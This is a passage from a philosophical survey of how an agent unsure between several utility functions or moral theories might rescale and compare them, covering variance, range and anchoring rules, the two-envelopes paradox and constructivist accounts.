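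Their first account of equal say uses geometry. An agent that averages can ignore a hypothesis whose representative gives every option the same utility, so we can measure a hypothesis's say by the distance from its representative to the nearest such constant function. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the nearest constant is the mean, and the distance is

√(Σ (uᵢ − m)²) = √n × standard deviation.

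Equal distances therefore require equal variances. (The paper's appendix omits the factor √n, but this doesn't affect the rule, because n is the same for every hypothesis.)

Other measures of distance lead to other rules. If we add up the absolute differences between the utilities and a constant, the nearest constant is the median, which gives the last rule in the table. If we count only the largest difference, the nearest constant is halfway between the best and worst utilities, and the distance is half the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues like Euclidean distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this argument alone doesn't establish the variance rule. Durand and colleagues warned against using Euclidean length to compare the sizes of gains and losses under different preferences.

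The second account uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote decides an election. Suppose an agent is choosing between options A and B, and we know only that the average of its other hypotheses could favour either option by any amount, with a probability that varies smoothly. We then add a tiny credence p in a hypothesis on which A is better than B by d. This changes the choice only if B was ahead by less than about pd, which has a probability proportional to d. When the choice does change, the gain on the new hypothesis is d, so the expected gain is proportional to d².

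Summing the chances over all pairs of options gives the mean absolute difference, while summing the expected gains gives the variance, because the average squared difference between two options is twice the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count expected gains, since a utilitarian cares much less about who decides on a pinprick than about who decides on a million lives. They tentatively conclude that the variance rule is best, because it is the only one that both accounts support.

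The proof requires us to measure gains in the units the rule itself assigns. If we measured them as fractions of each hypothesis's range, equal expected gains would make the outlier hypothesis's scale 50 times the other's, rather than 7.1 times. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it natural to use the same units for making decisions and for measuring how much say each hypothesis has. The proof also assumes that relabelling the options doesn't change the probabilities of what the other hypotheses recommend. Like the symmetric priors over cities, this assumption ignores the structure of real options. For example, most moral theories agree that torture is bad, so an agent that knows this isn't equally ignorant about every pair of options.

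### Clones and irrelevant information

Armstrong came to a different view of the range rule from his collaborators. He tested five of the six rules against several conditions, including these three:

| Rule | Gives reversed preferences the same scale | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes |
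| Mean-min | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean absolute difference | Yes | No | No |

Listing an option twice can change which option the variance rule favours. In the earlier example of three cities, the agent had a credence of 0.52 in the utilities (1, 0, 0) for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, and 0.48 in (0, 1, 0.5). The variance rule divides these utilities by their standard deviations, 0.471 and 0.408. Cardiff scores 0.52/0.471 = 1.10 and Bangkok 0.48/0.408 = 1.18, so the agent goes to Bangkok. If Bangkok is listed twice, once for each of two hotels that are equally good under both hypotheses, the standard deviations become 0.433 and 0.415. Cardiff then scores 1.20 and each Bangkok option 1.16, so the agent goes to Cardiff. Under the range rule, the agent goes to Cardiff in both cases.

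Someone who favours the variance rule can avoid this with a measure, which weights each option when calculating the mean and variance. If the two hotels share the weight that Bangkok had, nothing changes. Armstrong agrees that the test with duplicates matters less with a measure. But every rule except the range rule now depends on the weights as well as the options. In the example with 100 options, suppose the outlier hypothesis's best and worst options each have a weight of 0.49 and lie on opposite sides of the even split. The other 98 options share the remaining 0.02. The standard deviation of the outlier function rises from 0.07 to about 0.49, so its scale falls from seven times the even-split function's to almost the same.

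Irrelevant information can change the scales when the options are policies, or plans for what to do in each situation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a machine that can make ten paperclips or one that can make ten staples, and it can leave either machine off. On each hypothesis, a policy has an expected utility of 0.5 if it makes the right objects and 0 if it doesn't, so both utility functions have a standard deviation of 0.25 across the policies. Now suppose the label on the staple machine is equally likely to be red or blue, and the agent sees the colour before deciding. Some policies now make staples for only one colour and have an expected staple utility of 0.25. This lowers the staple function's standard deviation to 0.18, so the variance rule increases its scale by 41 per cent. With a hundred equally likely colours, the scale would be ten times what it was without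 the label.

Armstrong worries that an agent could never list every irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal or the height of the next animal it sees. However, such details affect the normalisation only if the variance is calculated over whole policies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest calculating the variance within each decision and then averaging over the decisions the agent might face. The agent faces the same two options whatever colour the label is, so the average doesn't change.

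### Options that nobody would choose

The range rule has its own weakness, which the economist Kenneth Arrow noted in 1951. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the rule is sensitive to adding or removing dominated options, which some alternative beats on one hypothesis and at least matches on all the others. For example, the machine that can make ten paperclips, ten staples or six of each might gain a fourth option, which makes nothing and destroys ten staples the agent already has. At equal credences, the agent originally made six of each. The new option doubles the range of the staple function, so the rule halves the value of each staple. Ten paperclips now add 0.5 to the average, six of each add 0.45 and ten staples add 0.25, so the agent makes ten paperclips. The doomsday option that Ecoffet and Lehman added to their trolley problem affected the variance rule in a similar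 way.

Armstrong suspects that this makes the agent vulnerable to extortion, since someone could change its priorities by creating a sufficiently terrible option. *Quantifying Inefficiency* proposes a measure that sets each utility function's range to 1 over only the undominated options. In the example, the agent then goes back to making six of each. But a new option that is best under one hypothesis can still change the scales.

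In a later proposal, Armstrong compares each hypothesis's best policy with a "random dictator" policy, which picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its credence and follows that hypothesis's best policy. The rule scales each hypothesis's utility function so that its best policy has an expected utility exactly 1 higher than the random dictator's. Duplicate options don't affect the scaling, and neither does an option that no hypothesis ranks first, such as destroying the staples.

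However, the rule gives extra weight to hypotheses that already have high credence. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 in staples and 0.1 in paperclips. The random dictator makes ten staples with probability 0.9, so on the 0-to-1 functions it scores 0.9 for staples and 0.1 for paperclips. The gaps to the best policies are 0.1 and 0.9, so the scales are 10 and 1.1. Multiplying by the credences gives 9 for staples and 0.11 for paperclips, a ratio of 81 to 1, although the credences are only 9 to 1. Armstrong calls this double counting and says that the obvious fixes make the result discontinuous. The scale is also undefined if the random dictator's policy is already optimal on some hypothesis, because the gap is then zero.

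### Rescaling for each decision

Lockhart applied the range rule separately to each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such rules narrow, and contrast them with broad rules, which fix the scales once for all the decisions an agent might face. They show that narrow rules can make the agent's choices go in circles:

| Option | Hypothesis R (credence 0.4) | Hypothesis S (0.3) | Hypothesis T (0.3) |
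|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options available, any narrow rule makes the gap between them the same size on every hypothesis, so the agent picks the option favoured by the hypotheses with more total credence. It chooses Y over X because R and T favour Y and have a total credence of 0.7. It chooses Z over Y because R and S favour Z and also total 0.7, and X over Z because S and T favour X and total 0.6. If we instead fix the scales using all three options, the columns already have the same range and variance. The averages are 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, so Z is best.

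In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) objects that Lockhart's rule can also lead to a course of action that is worse than some alternative on every theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson makes a similar objection to variance normalisation and several other methods, including acting on the most probable theory, which he once defended.

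Suppose an agent considers three hypotheses equally probable and receives three offers. Each offer adds 1 unit of value on two of the hypotheses and subtracts 3 on the third, with a different hypothesis losing each time. Under any narrow rule, the agent accepts every offer, because accepting is better on two of the three equally probable hypotheses. Together, the offers change the value on each hypothesis by 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so refusing all three would have been better on every hypothesis. With fixed and equal scales, the agent would refuse each one.

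Narrow rules also ignore differences in how much is at stake, a criticism Sepielli (2006) makes in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*. Telling a lie may matter a great deal on Kant's moral theory and very little on utilitarianism, but a narrow rule makes the decision equally important on both.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, study the same choice for groups of people. They look for a way to combine people's preferences that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a strong Pareto condition, and treats everyone alike. They prove that no method can also meet both of these conditions:

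- The ranking of the available options does not depend on preferences about unavailable ones.
- Removing an available option does not change how the rest are ranked.

Either condition can be weakened so that it applies only to options that each person finds exactly as good as some lottery over the others. If there are enough possible options, weakening only the second condition leaves one method, which sets each person's range to 1 over the available options and adds up the utilities. Weakening only the first also leaves one method, which sets the range to 1 over all possible options. These methods correspond to the narrow and broad range rules, respectively, at equal credences.

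An example from the economist Pearce shows why unavailable options might matter. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies. Under y, the fifth child is cured but the other four get 1,000 toys each. If we scale each child's utility to have a range of 1 over just these two options, x wins by 4 to 1. But if every child's range also includes dying, the gap between 1,000 and 1,001 toys is a tiny fraction of that range, and y wins.

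The variance rule fails even the weakened conditions, because adding an option in the middle of everyone's range changes the variances. Anyone who uses the rule must deny that such options are irrelevant. The theorems assume that everyone counts equally, so they don't directly apply to hypotheses with unequal credences.

### Rescaling once for all decisions

A broad rule needs a set of all the decisions the agent might face and a probability for each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the agent's fundamental prior, meaning its credences before it had any evidence. If the agent used its current credences, the scales would change as it learned, and it might knowingly make a choice that it would regret after they changed.

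Broad rules are hard to apply because the agent must know where an option lies among all possible options. One reply is that these rules aim to define the right choice under uncertainty, which is a separate question from what procedure a person should follow. That doesn't help anyone designing an agent that must calculate its scales.

Broad rules also limit fanaticism only on average. Suppose the universe has room for either a thousand people or, with a probability of 0.01, a million, and each life has a value between 0 and 1. The range of total utilitarianism is the number of people there is room for, so its expected range is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990. The range of average utilitarianism is 1 in either case. A broad range rule divides each function by its expected range. If the agent then learns that there is room for a million people, the range of the rescaled total function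 is 1,000,000/10,990, or about 91. An agent with a credence of 0.01 in total utilitarianism and 0.99 in average utilitarianism would then give total utilitarianism almost as much weight in its decisions as average utilitarianism. If there is room for only a thousand, the rescaled range is about 0.09 and total utilitarianism has almost no weight. This happens because the rule lets decisions differ in how much is at stake, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want.

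### Credences that depend on the action

An agent can also change the hypotheses' influence by adjusting its credences instead of the scales. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that an agent should give less credence to a theory when circumstances make its evaluations unreliable. In the paper's main method, for each action, the agent multiplies its credence in each theory by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how reliable the theory's evaluation of that action is, then rescales the results to sum to one.

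In one example, a firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It has time to put out the fire in only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. One theory gives the left room a value of 1 and the right room 0, and another gives them 4 and 3. The robot's initial credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. It has little computing power, so its predictions about the insulin are poor. Only the second theory's evaluation of the right room is reliable, because that theory applies a rule to save lives.

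For the left room, both theories are equally unreliable, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right room, the adjusted credences are 0.13 and 0.87, and the average is 2.61. The robot therefore goes to the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that, with either of the two adjustment methods they consider, averaging can violate even a weak Pareto condition, which requires the agent to prefer an option that is better on every hypothesis.

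They don't regard this as a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, using a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley. By their account, women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the robot should choose the right room.

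The robot's choice also depends on the theories' zero points. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's values, its preferences stay the same, but the left room now averages 1 and the right room 0. In Fallenstein and Stiennon's model, the zero points cancel because the agent's actions can't affect which hypothesis is true. Here the zero points don't cancel, because the credences vary with the action. We could avoid such credences by modelling the unreliable forecast as uncertainty about facts. The robot could then keep its credences in the theories fixed and lower its confidence that the insulin will be needed.

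### Does a hypothesis deserve equal say?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that we can be unfair to people but not to theories. Someone might have too little credence in Kant's moral theory, but if her credence is right, it isn't unfair to the theory when another outweighs it in an average. And if a theory implies that little is at stake in most decisions, we should represent it that way.

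Their reply depends on which of three possible aims normalisation has. The first is to describe how the theories' values really compare, and the three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on that. The second is to guide decisions even when the real comparison is different, because following the real comparison would be fanatical. Their example is someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. The third is to find a reasonable common scale for theories whose values don't compare at all.

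Ecoffet and Lehman combine comparison with normalisation. Following MacAskill, they suggest that an agent should first average the theories that share a unit, then treat the result as one theory and normalise it against the rest. But the two theories in the example about lying share a unit, so the agent would average them first. Their average would be almost entirely about lying, and normalising it against other theories would not restore utilitarianism's influence.

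The paperclip and staple hypotheses fall under the third aim, since their preferences don't imply any comparison that a rule could get wrong. A designer can therefore reasonably require equal say, but as the six rules show, this doesn't determine the scales until the designer also chooses what to equalise and over which options. The objection is stronger under the second aim. If staples mattered twice as much on one hypothesis as paperclips do on the other, an agent that gave both functions the same range would knowingly give up expected value to limit the influence of improbable hypotheses.

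## Are there facts that compare preference strength across hypotheses?

A normalisation rule sets a hypothesis's scale from the pattern of its utilities alone. If there were facts about how a gain on one hypothesis compares in size with a gain on another, an agent could use the scales that fit those facts and wouldn't need such a rule. Many philosophers doubt that such facts exist.

### The sceptics' argument

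In 1989 James Hudson imagined an agent who is certain that either pleasure or self-realisation is the only thing of value, but doesn't know which. He called the two theories' units "hedons" and "reals". Hudson concluded that these units have no common measure, so no reasonable decision procedure can take the agent's uncertainty into account.

Riedener discusses this argument alongside two later ones. Edward Gracely (1996) compared total utilitarianism with a version that gives no weight to creating new lives. He saw no way to tell whether a small loss on the second theory matters more than a large loss of uncreated lives on the first, because each theory's scale of wrongness applies only within its own ranking. John Broome (2012) pointed out that total utilitarianism measures value in wellbeing and average utilitarianism in wellbeing per person. Averaging the two would be like averaging a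 distance in kilometres with a speed in kilometres per hour, and Broome thinks most theories are incomparable in this way.

*Moral Uncertainty* presents a more general argument, due to Ittay Nissan-Rozen (2015), which we can set out in four steps:

1. On a single hypothesis, claims about the sizes of differences in value are claims about gambles. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C if B for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C.
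2. If the hypothesis satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, its ranking of gambles leaves the unit of its utility function open.
3. There is nothing more to value on a hypothesis than its ranking of gambles.
4. It is therefore meaningless to say that a unit on one hypothesis is larger than, smaller than or equal to a unit on another.

The third step is true by definition for the agent that is unsure about paperclips and staples, because each of its hypotheses is just a preference relation. But a moral theory may contain more than a ranking, such as an explanation of why some outcomes are better than others. Most replies to the sceptics rely on this extra content.

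Hudson's argument is weaker than the general one. Someone can be certain that either her euros or her dollars are about to become worthless, and still know what each would buy if it kept its value. Prices give her a common measure, so being sure that one of two things is worthless doesn't rule out comparing them. The sceptic can still fairly ask what could serve as the common measure when the choice is between pleasure and self-realisation.

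Brian Hedden (2016) argues that even a natural way of comparing preference strength across theories can lead to absurd choices. Suppose an agent is unsure whether average or total happiness matters, and counts one unit of average happiness as equal to one unit of total happiness. It can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but this would halve average happiness. If the average starts at 1, it falls by 0.5 while the total rises by 6 billion. An agent that weights each view by its credence in it will increase the population unless its credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion. Hedden argues that changing the units doesn't help, because for any fixed fall in average happiness, the average view will dominate when the population increase is small enough and the total view will dominate when it is large enough.

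Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept this conclusion rather than give up the comparison. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that such cases show, at most, that some pairs of theories can't be compared.

### Comparisons that seem plain

MacAskill and his co-authors describe three kinds of case in which they think a comparison is intuitively clear. In the first, two moral views differ on a single issue. For example, most people would agree that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights like ours than if they don't. In the second, two complete theories disagree only about who counts morally. In the third, someone changes their mind. Laura, for example, used to think that stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous.

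Their main example of theories that disagree about who counts is a pair of utilitarian theories, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. Suppose the second theory gives an animal's life half the value of a human's, and consider three possible worlds:

| World | Humans only | All sentient creatures |
|---|---|---|
| No sentient creatures | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
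| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

It seems natural to give a human life the same value on both theories, as the table does. A normalisation rule can't account for this shared content. If we set both ranges to 1, a human life is worth 0.01 on the humans-only theory and 0.002 on the other, so someone who became convinced that animals matter would have to conclude that people matter a fifth as much as she had thought.

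A sceptic could try to explain these intuitions away by saying that Laura has only moved theft from corporations down her ranking of possible actions, say from the 40th percentile to the 20th, without any change in how much it matters. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that we can't average ranks alone, yet averaging seems reasonable in such cases. Someone who is fairly unsure whether animals have rights should not order factory-farmed chicken, even if she thinks it slightly more likely than not that ordering it would be a little better. But a sceptic who uses a normalisation rule can also average and may reach the same verdict, so the example supports giving the theories scales but doesn't show that there is a fact about which scales are correct.

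The authors accept that other comparisons are unclear or perhaps impossible, even between similar theories. Prioritarianism, for example, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Compared with utilitarianism, it might place the same value on helping the well-off and more on helping the badly off, or the same value on helping the badly off and less on helping the well-off. Its ranking of outcomes is the same either way.

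### Anchoring on common ground

Jacob Ross proposed in 2006 that we scale two theories by something they agree about. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* summarises the method. We find two options, i and j, that are not a point of contention between the theories, and rescale the second theory's function until

u₁(i) − u₁(j) = u₂(i) − u₂(j).

This sets the scale for all other options, including those the theories disagree about. In the three-worlds example, i would be the world with 100 humans and j the empty one.

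Christian Tarsney offers a similar account, based on sources of value that the theories share. Suppose one theory values only pleasure and another values pleasure and beauty. Tarsney thinks that the value of a given pleasure doesn't depend on whether beauty also has value, so both theories should give it the same number. Riedener reports that Tarsney compares this with ordinary uncertainty about facts. When we don't know whether a button will save five people or kill ten, we assume that the value of pleasure is the same either way.

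Riedener replies that the two cases need different explanations. If the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration, what the button does doesn't affect that value. But we can't infer from this how valuable the same pleasure would have been if a different theory of value were true. Tarsney himself applies his method only to theories that share some content, and accepts that groups of comparable theories may be few and small.

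Anchoring runs into trouble when there is more than one thing to agree about. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, a human life is worth the same as a chicken's, and on the other it is worth a million chickens' lives. The agent could give a human life the value 1 on both hypotheses, or do the same for a chicken's life:

| Anchor | Life | Equal value | Human worth a million chickens | Average |
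|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Chicken | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.5000005 |
| Chicken = 1 | Human | 1 | 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 |
| | Chicken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, a human life is worth about two chicken lives with the human as the anchor, and about 500,000 with the chicken as the anchor. An agent that could save either one human or a thousand chickens would save the chickens in the first case and the human in the second.

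Other scales give answers in between. If we start with the human anchor and multiply the second hypothesis's function by k, a human life is worth

(1 + k) / (1 + 0.000001k)

chickens' lives. This is about 2 when k is 1, exactly 1,000 when k is 1,000, and about 500,000 when k is a million. With a suitable k, we can get any exchange rate between one and a million.

In 2009 Sepielli suggested anchoring on ratios instead. If two hypotheses agree about how the step from z to y compares with the step from y to x, we set the step from y to x to the same size on both. But suppose two hypotheses agree that each additional human saved adds as much value as the last, and that the same is true of chickens, yet disagree about how many chickens are worth one human. The rule then requires the value of a human life to be equal on both hypotheses, and the value of a chicken's life to be equal too, but no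 choice of scale makes both equal.

There is some reason to prefer the human anchor here. If the second hypothesis gave chickens no value, only humans would have value under both hypotheses, as in the example of the three worlds. The human anchor leads smoothly to that case. As the second hypothesis gives chickens less value, the average value of a human life approaches that of two chickens' lives, whereas with the chicken anchor it grows without limit. But this argument assumes that the comparison is clear when chickens don't count at all. Someone who started from a theory on which only chickens matter could defend the chicken anchor the same way.

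The conflict doesn't depend on comparing different species. Brian Tomasik's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering, quotes an example from a 2013 post by AlexMennen that we can apply to the three cities. Suppose we are sure that our traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, but think it equally likely that her utility for Bangkok is halfway from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's or only a tenth of the way. We can send her to Bangkok, or give her a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of Cardiff and an 80 per cent chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1 on both hypotheses, Bangkok averages 0.3 and the gamble 0.2. If we instead set Amsterdam to 0 and Bangkok to 1, Cardiff is worth 2 or 10, so the gamble averages 1.2 and Bangkok 1.

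Cardiff and Bangkok are each better than Amsterdam under both hypotheses. To use either comparison as an anchor, we would already have to know that the gap between the two cities is the same size under both hypotheses, but we need the anchor to compare those sizes.

### The two-envelopes paradox

The chicken example resembles a well-known puzzle about money. One of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much as the other, and you pick one at random. Call the amount in it x. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain x/2 or 2x, so its expected value is

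0.5 × x/2 + 0.5 × 2x = 1.25x,

and you should apparently swap. But the same reasoning would then tell you to swap back.

If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, then x is $10 when the other envelope contains 2x and $20 when it contains x/2. Swapping is therefore equally likely to gain or lose $10. The calculation mistakenly treats x as a fixed unit, although it stands for a different amount in each case.

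On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a moral version in which we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. He supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, though he notes that the underlying estimate is outdated. In the example, we think it equally likely that each animal counts the same and that animals count in proportion to their neurons. Helping the elephants is then worth either 2 or 1/2 times as much as helping the human, which averages 1.25. Helping the human is worth either 1/2 or 2 times as much as helping the elephants, which also averages 1.25.

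Tomasik argues that the puzzle has a solution if the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we care only about the amount of pleasure in the world and know that a happy human has 1 unit of it. We have studied elephants less closely, so we think it equally likely that two of them together have 0.5 or 2 units. Creating the elephants then has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 1 for creating the human. No equally good calculation favors the human, because both numbers measure the same quantity.

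If the uncertainty is about values, there are two utility functions and no such quantity. The first assigns 1 to the human and 0.5 to the elephants, and the second assigns 1 to the human and 2 to the elephants. The averages are 1 for the human and 1.25 for the elephants, but multiplying the first function by 1,000 makes them 500.5 and 251. Tomasik concludes that no factor is right, and that this is another form of the old problem of comparing utility between people. He prefers to imagine the two views as factions that bargain over how to divide the agent's resources.

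Some writers on animal welfare reply that the uncertainty in such cases is mostly factual. They argue that we know from our own experience how bad pain is, whichever theory of consciousness is correct, and that learning humans have fewer neurons than we thought wouldn't make a headache hurt less. On this view, the human anchor is correct because we already understand human pain and are unsure how much of the same thing a chicken or an elephant feels.

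Critics have applied the same reasoning to a meeting with an equally intelligent alien. Each side would use its own pain as the unit and could conclude that the other's pain probably matters more. One critic imagined a person who has lost all memory of pain and thinks an alien's pain is equally likely to be twice or half as bad as her own. She has no reason to favour either side, so she would accept a penny to help a human instead of an alien. Once she feels pain again, she takes it as her unit and pays two pennies to help the alien instead. She loses a penny overall, and she could have predicted this because it would happen however the pain felt.

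The defenders reply that some of the things she could learn must change her probabilities. If she thinks each kind of pain must measure either 5 or 10, and that the two differ, then on learning that hers measures 10 she can infer that the alien's measures 5. This answers the case of the penny as long as there is a limit to how bad pain can be. It also makes the calculation depend on a prior over amounts of pain, measured on a scale that applies to both species.

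The human anchor is less useful when we are unsure what matters in human lives. Someone might think that satisfying a certain preference is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as avoiding a certain pain. The paradox then returns, even though we know both from experience. The anchor doesn't help the agent that is unsure about paperclips and staples, since that agent is unsure about values and has no experience of either kind to use as a unit.

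### Louder and quieter versions of a theory

The general argument for scepticism assumes that two utility functions describe the same theory if they rank all gambles in the same way. Ross denied this, suggesting that two theories can rank all gambles identically but differ on how disappointed we should be when things go badly. If so, doubling a utility function may produce a different theory rather than another description of the same one.

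Riedener illustrates the idea with two versions of a theory that values only pleasure. According to the "Keyed Up" version, you should be extremely disappointed if you caused someone a hangnail. According to the "Calmed Down" version, you should be only mildly disappointed if you caused the torture of masses of people. Both versions rank torture far below a hangnail. MacAskill has defended a related view by comparing value with electric charge. We can measure charge in coulombs or faradays, but an object still has a definite amount of it, and he thinks the same could be true of value.

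If theories come in such versions, we can be unsure which version is true. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in the paperclip hypothesis with a scale of 1, 0.25 in a quiet staple hypothesis with a scale of 1, and 0.25 in a loud staple hypothesis with a scale of 3. The agent makes the same choices as one with a credence of 0.5 in a single staple hypothesis with a scale of 2, the average of 1 and 3. The two-envelopes problem doesn't arise, because the scales are now amounts of a real quantity and we can average them without first choosing an anchor.

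However, it is hard to see what could count as evidence for the loud version, since an agent certain of either version would make the same choices. Riedener also doubts that there is any real difference between the versions. If one person has Keyed Up attitudes and another has Calmed Down ones, all in the same proportions, he thinks the first person is just more emotional and neither is mistaken about value. Treating a hangnail as being as bad as a death would be a mistake, but it would also change the ranking.

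Another difficulty with defining value by the attitudes we ought to have is that not every reason for an attitude bears on value. If a millionaire offers you £100 to be pleased about a cup of mud, you have a reason to be pleased about it, but that doesn't make the mud valuable. A defender of the definition must say which reasons count without assuming that we already know what is valuable.

### Whatever the true theory assigns

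Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that agents can do without theories, and therefore without comparisons between them. An agent can have beliefs about the true utility function without knowing which function it is, in the way that we can have beliefs about the winner of the next election. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the formula. If u stands for "the true utility function, whatever it is", the expected value of an action a is

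Σ cr(u(a) = λ) · λ,

where cr is the agent's credence and the sum runs over every value λ that a might have.

An agent unsure about paperclips and staples might have credences of 0.5 each that the true value of ten staples is 1 and that it is 0. Their expected value is then 0.5. The agent hasn't compared the units of a paperclip theory and a staple theory, because all its credences are about a single function. But if it had a credence of 0.5 in the value 2 rather than 1, it would make ten staples, just as it did when we doubled the staple function. It needs a reason to have one set of credences rather than the other, and that would also be a reason to choose one scale over another.

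Aboodi (2022) makes this objection in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, published in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. Aboodi agrees with Carr that comparisons cause no trouble once an agent's credences all concern functions with the same unit. But Aboodi argues that the agent must be able to justify those credences, and that avoiding theories doesn't make this any easier.

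Aboodi's example is a man called Extani*, who is unsure whether eating fish is permissible. He trusts two experts, the philosophers Peter Singer and W. D. Ross. Singer recommends maximising the expected value of a function F1, and Ross recommends maximising that of another function, F2. Extani* is thinking only about which function gives the right answer, not about moral theories. He still can't justify averaging F1 and F2, because he has no reason to think that they use the same unit.

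The proposal can work, according to Aboodi, when the agent constructs all the hypotheses herself and uses one unit throughout. A woman called Inti has conflicting intuitions about eating fish. It seems to her that animal suffering matters very little compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this intuition is a prejudice. She gives neutral actions a value of 0 and eating the fish a value of 1, on the assumption that her intuition is correct. Keeping the same unit in mind, she then evaluates her options on the assumption that the intuition is wrong:

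| | Eat the fish | Avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal suffering hardly matters | 1 | −1 |
| It matters as much as human suffering | −6 | −1 |
| Average at equal credence | −2.5 | −1 |

Inti therefore avoids the fish. Avoiding it has the same value in both rows because all her evidence supports treating her frustrated craving as equally bad whether or not animals matter. The values would be just as justified if she thought of each row as a moral theory. Aboodi concludes that the comparison depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Someone may know how the values compare when she is torn between her own intuitions, but usually not when she is torn between experts.

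Inti's decision depends on the comparison. If we multiply the values in the second row by k, eating is better by 2 on the first assumption and worse by 5k on the second, so she should eat the fish if k is below 0.4. Aboodi thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that Inti can't keep the unit fixed. That seems fair in her case, where both assumptions concern the same meal and craving, but an agent choosing between paperclips and staples has nothing comparable to hold constant.

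### Scales as the agent's own preferences

If neither the hypotheses nor the world determines the scales, the agent might set them itself, as free parameters that express what it wants when it is unsure which hypothesis is true. We can't infer how someone will choose between gambles from her ranking of outcomes alone, so we also have to ask about her attitude to gambles. Similarly, we can't infer what she will choose when she is unsure between hypotheses from her ranking of gambles under each one, so we have to ask about that too. A normalisation rule would then be wrong whenever it conflicted with her answer.

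Riedener reads Amelia Hicks (2018) as defending a view of this kind for moral uncertainty. Hicks holds that the utilities a person assigns to the possible results, not the moral theories' own evaluations, determine which action has the highest expected utility for her. Riedener grants that this fits the usual approach in decision theory, which lets people prefer whatever they like as long as their preferences are consistent.

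But he thinks it must be incomplete. Someone with no preferences about the scales would get no guidance. Someone else could decide on a whim that pleasure is 113.27 times as valuable if beauty also has value, and we would have no grounds to criticise her. Nor could we criticise a man who has a tiny credence in the theory that he is a superior being who should do as he pleases, but gives that theory enough weight to settle every decision. Riedener adds that if no answer can be wrong, we can't call these answers beliefs.

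These objections are strongest if we think moral questions have better and worse answers. They are weaker against a designer who chooses scales for an artificial agent and says openly that the scales reflect what she wants it to do. Riedener's complaint would apply directly to a designer who wanted the agent to discover the right balance between its hypotheses, because on this view there is no right balance to find.

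### Comparisons as judgements about gambles

Riedener's own account lies between free choice and independent facts about value. He separates three questions that sceptics tend to conflate: what a comparison means, whether any comparisons are true, and what makes them true.

He answers the first with the definition from his version of Harsanyi's theorem, under which one difference is larger than another if it counts for more in the agent's ranking of gambles under uncertainty. He thereby rejects the sceptics' assumption that only gambles within a single hypothesis can give such claims a meaning.

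To show that some comparisons are true, he uses an extreme case. A million animals could live long, happy lives, at the cost of a hangnail for one person. Otherwise they will live long lives of torture. An agent has a credence of 0.99 in a theory on which all welfare counts and 0.01 in one on which only human welfare counts. Riedener thinks that the agent should clearly choose the happy lives. If D is the total gain from this choice on the first theory and h is the cost of the hangnail on the second, an agent that averages makes the choice when

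0.99 × D > 0.01 × h.

So h is less than 99 times D. The comparison is very rough, but anyone who shares Riedener's judgement and accepts his axioms is committed to it. If no comparisons were true, the agent could rank two options only when every hypothesis with positive credence agreed about them, which would leave almost all its decisions open. Riedener calls it ad hoc for a sceptic to choose the happy lives simply because the first theory is more probable. How good a gamble is depends on both probabilities and values, so if the values aren't comparable, we can't decide by the probabilities alone.

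His answer to the third question first appeared in an article, Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*. According to constructivism, comparisons are true because they are what ideally reasonable deliberation about one's own uncertainty would lead to. They don't describe anything that exists independently of uncertain agents. Riedener suggests three norms of reasonable belief that could guide the deliberation, each of which applies when other things are equal:

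- Simplicity: prefer a simpler distribution of credences to a more complex one.
- Conservatism: when new evidence arrives, prefer the least radical change of credences that takes account of it.
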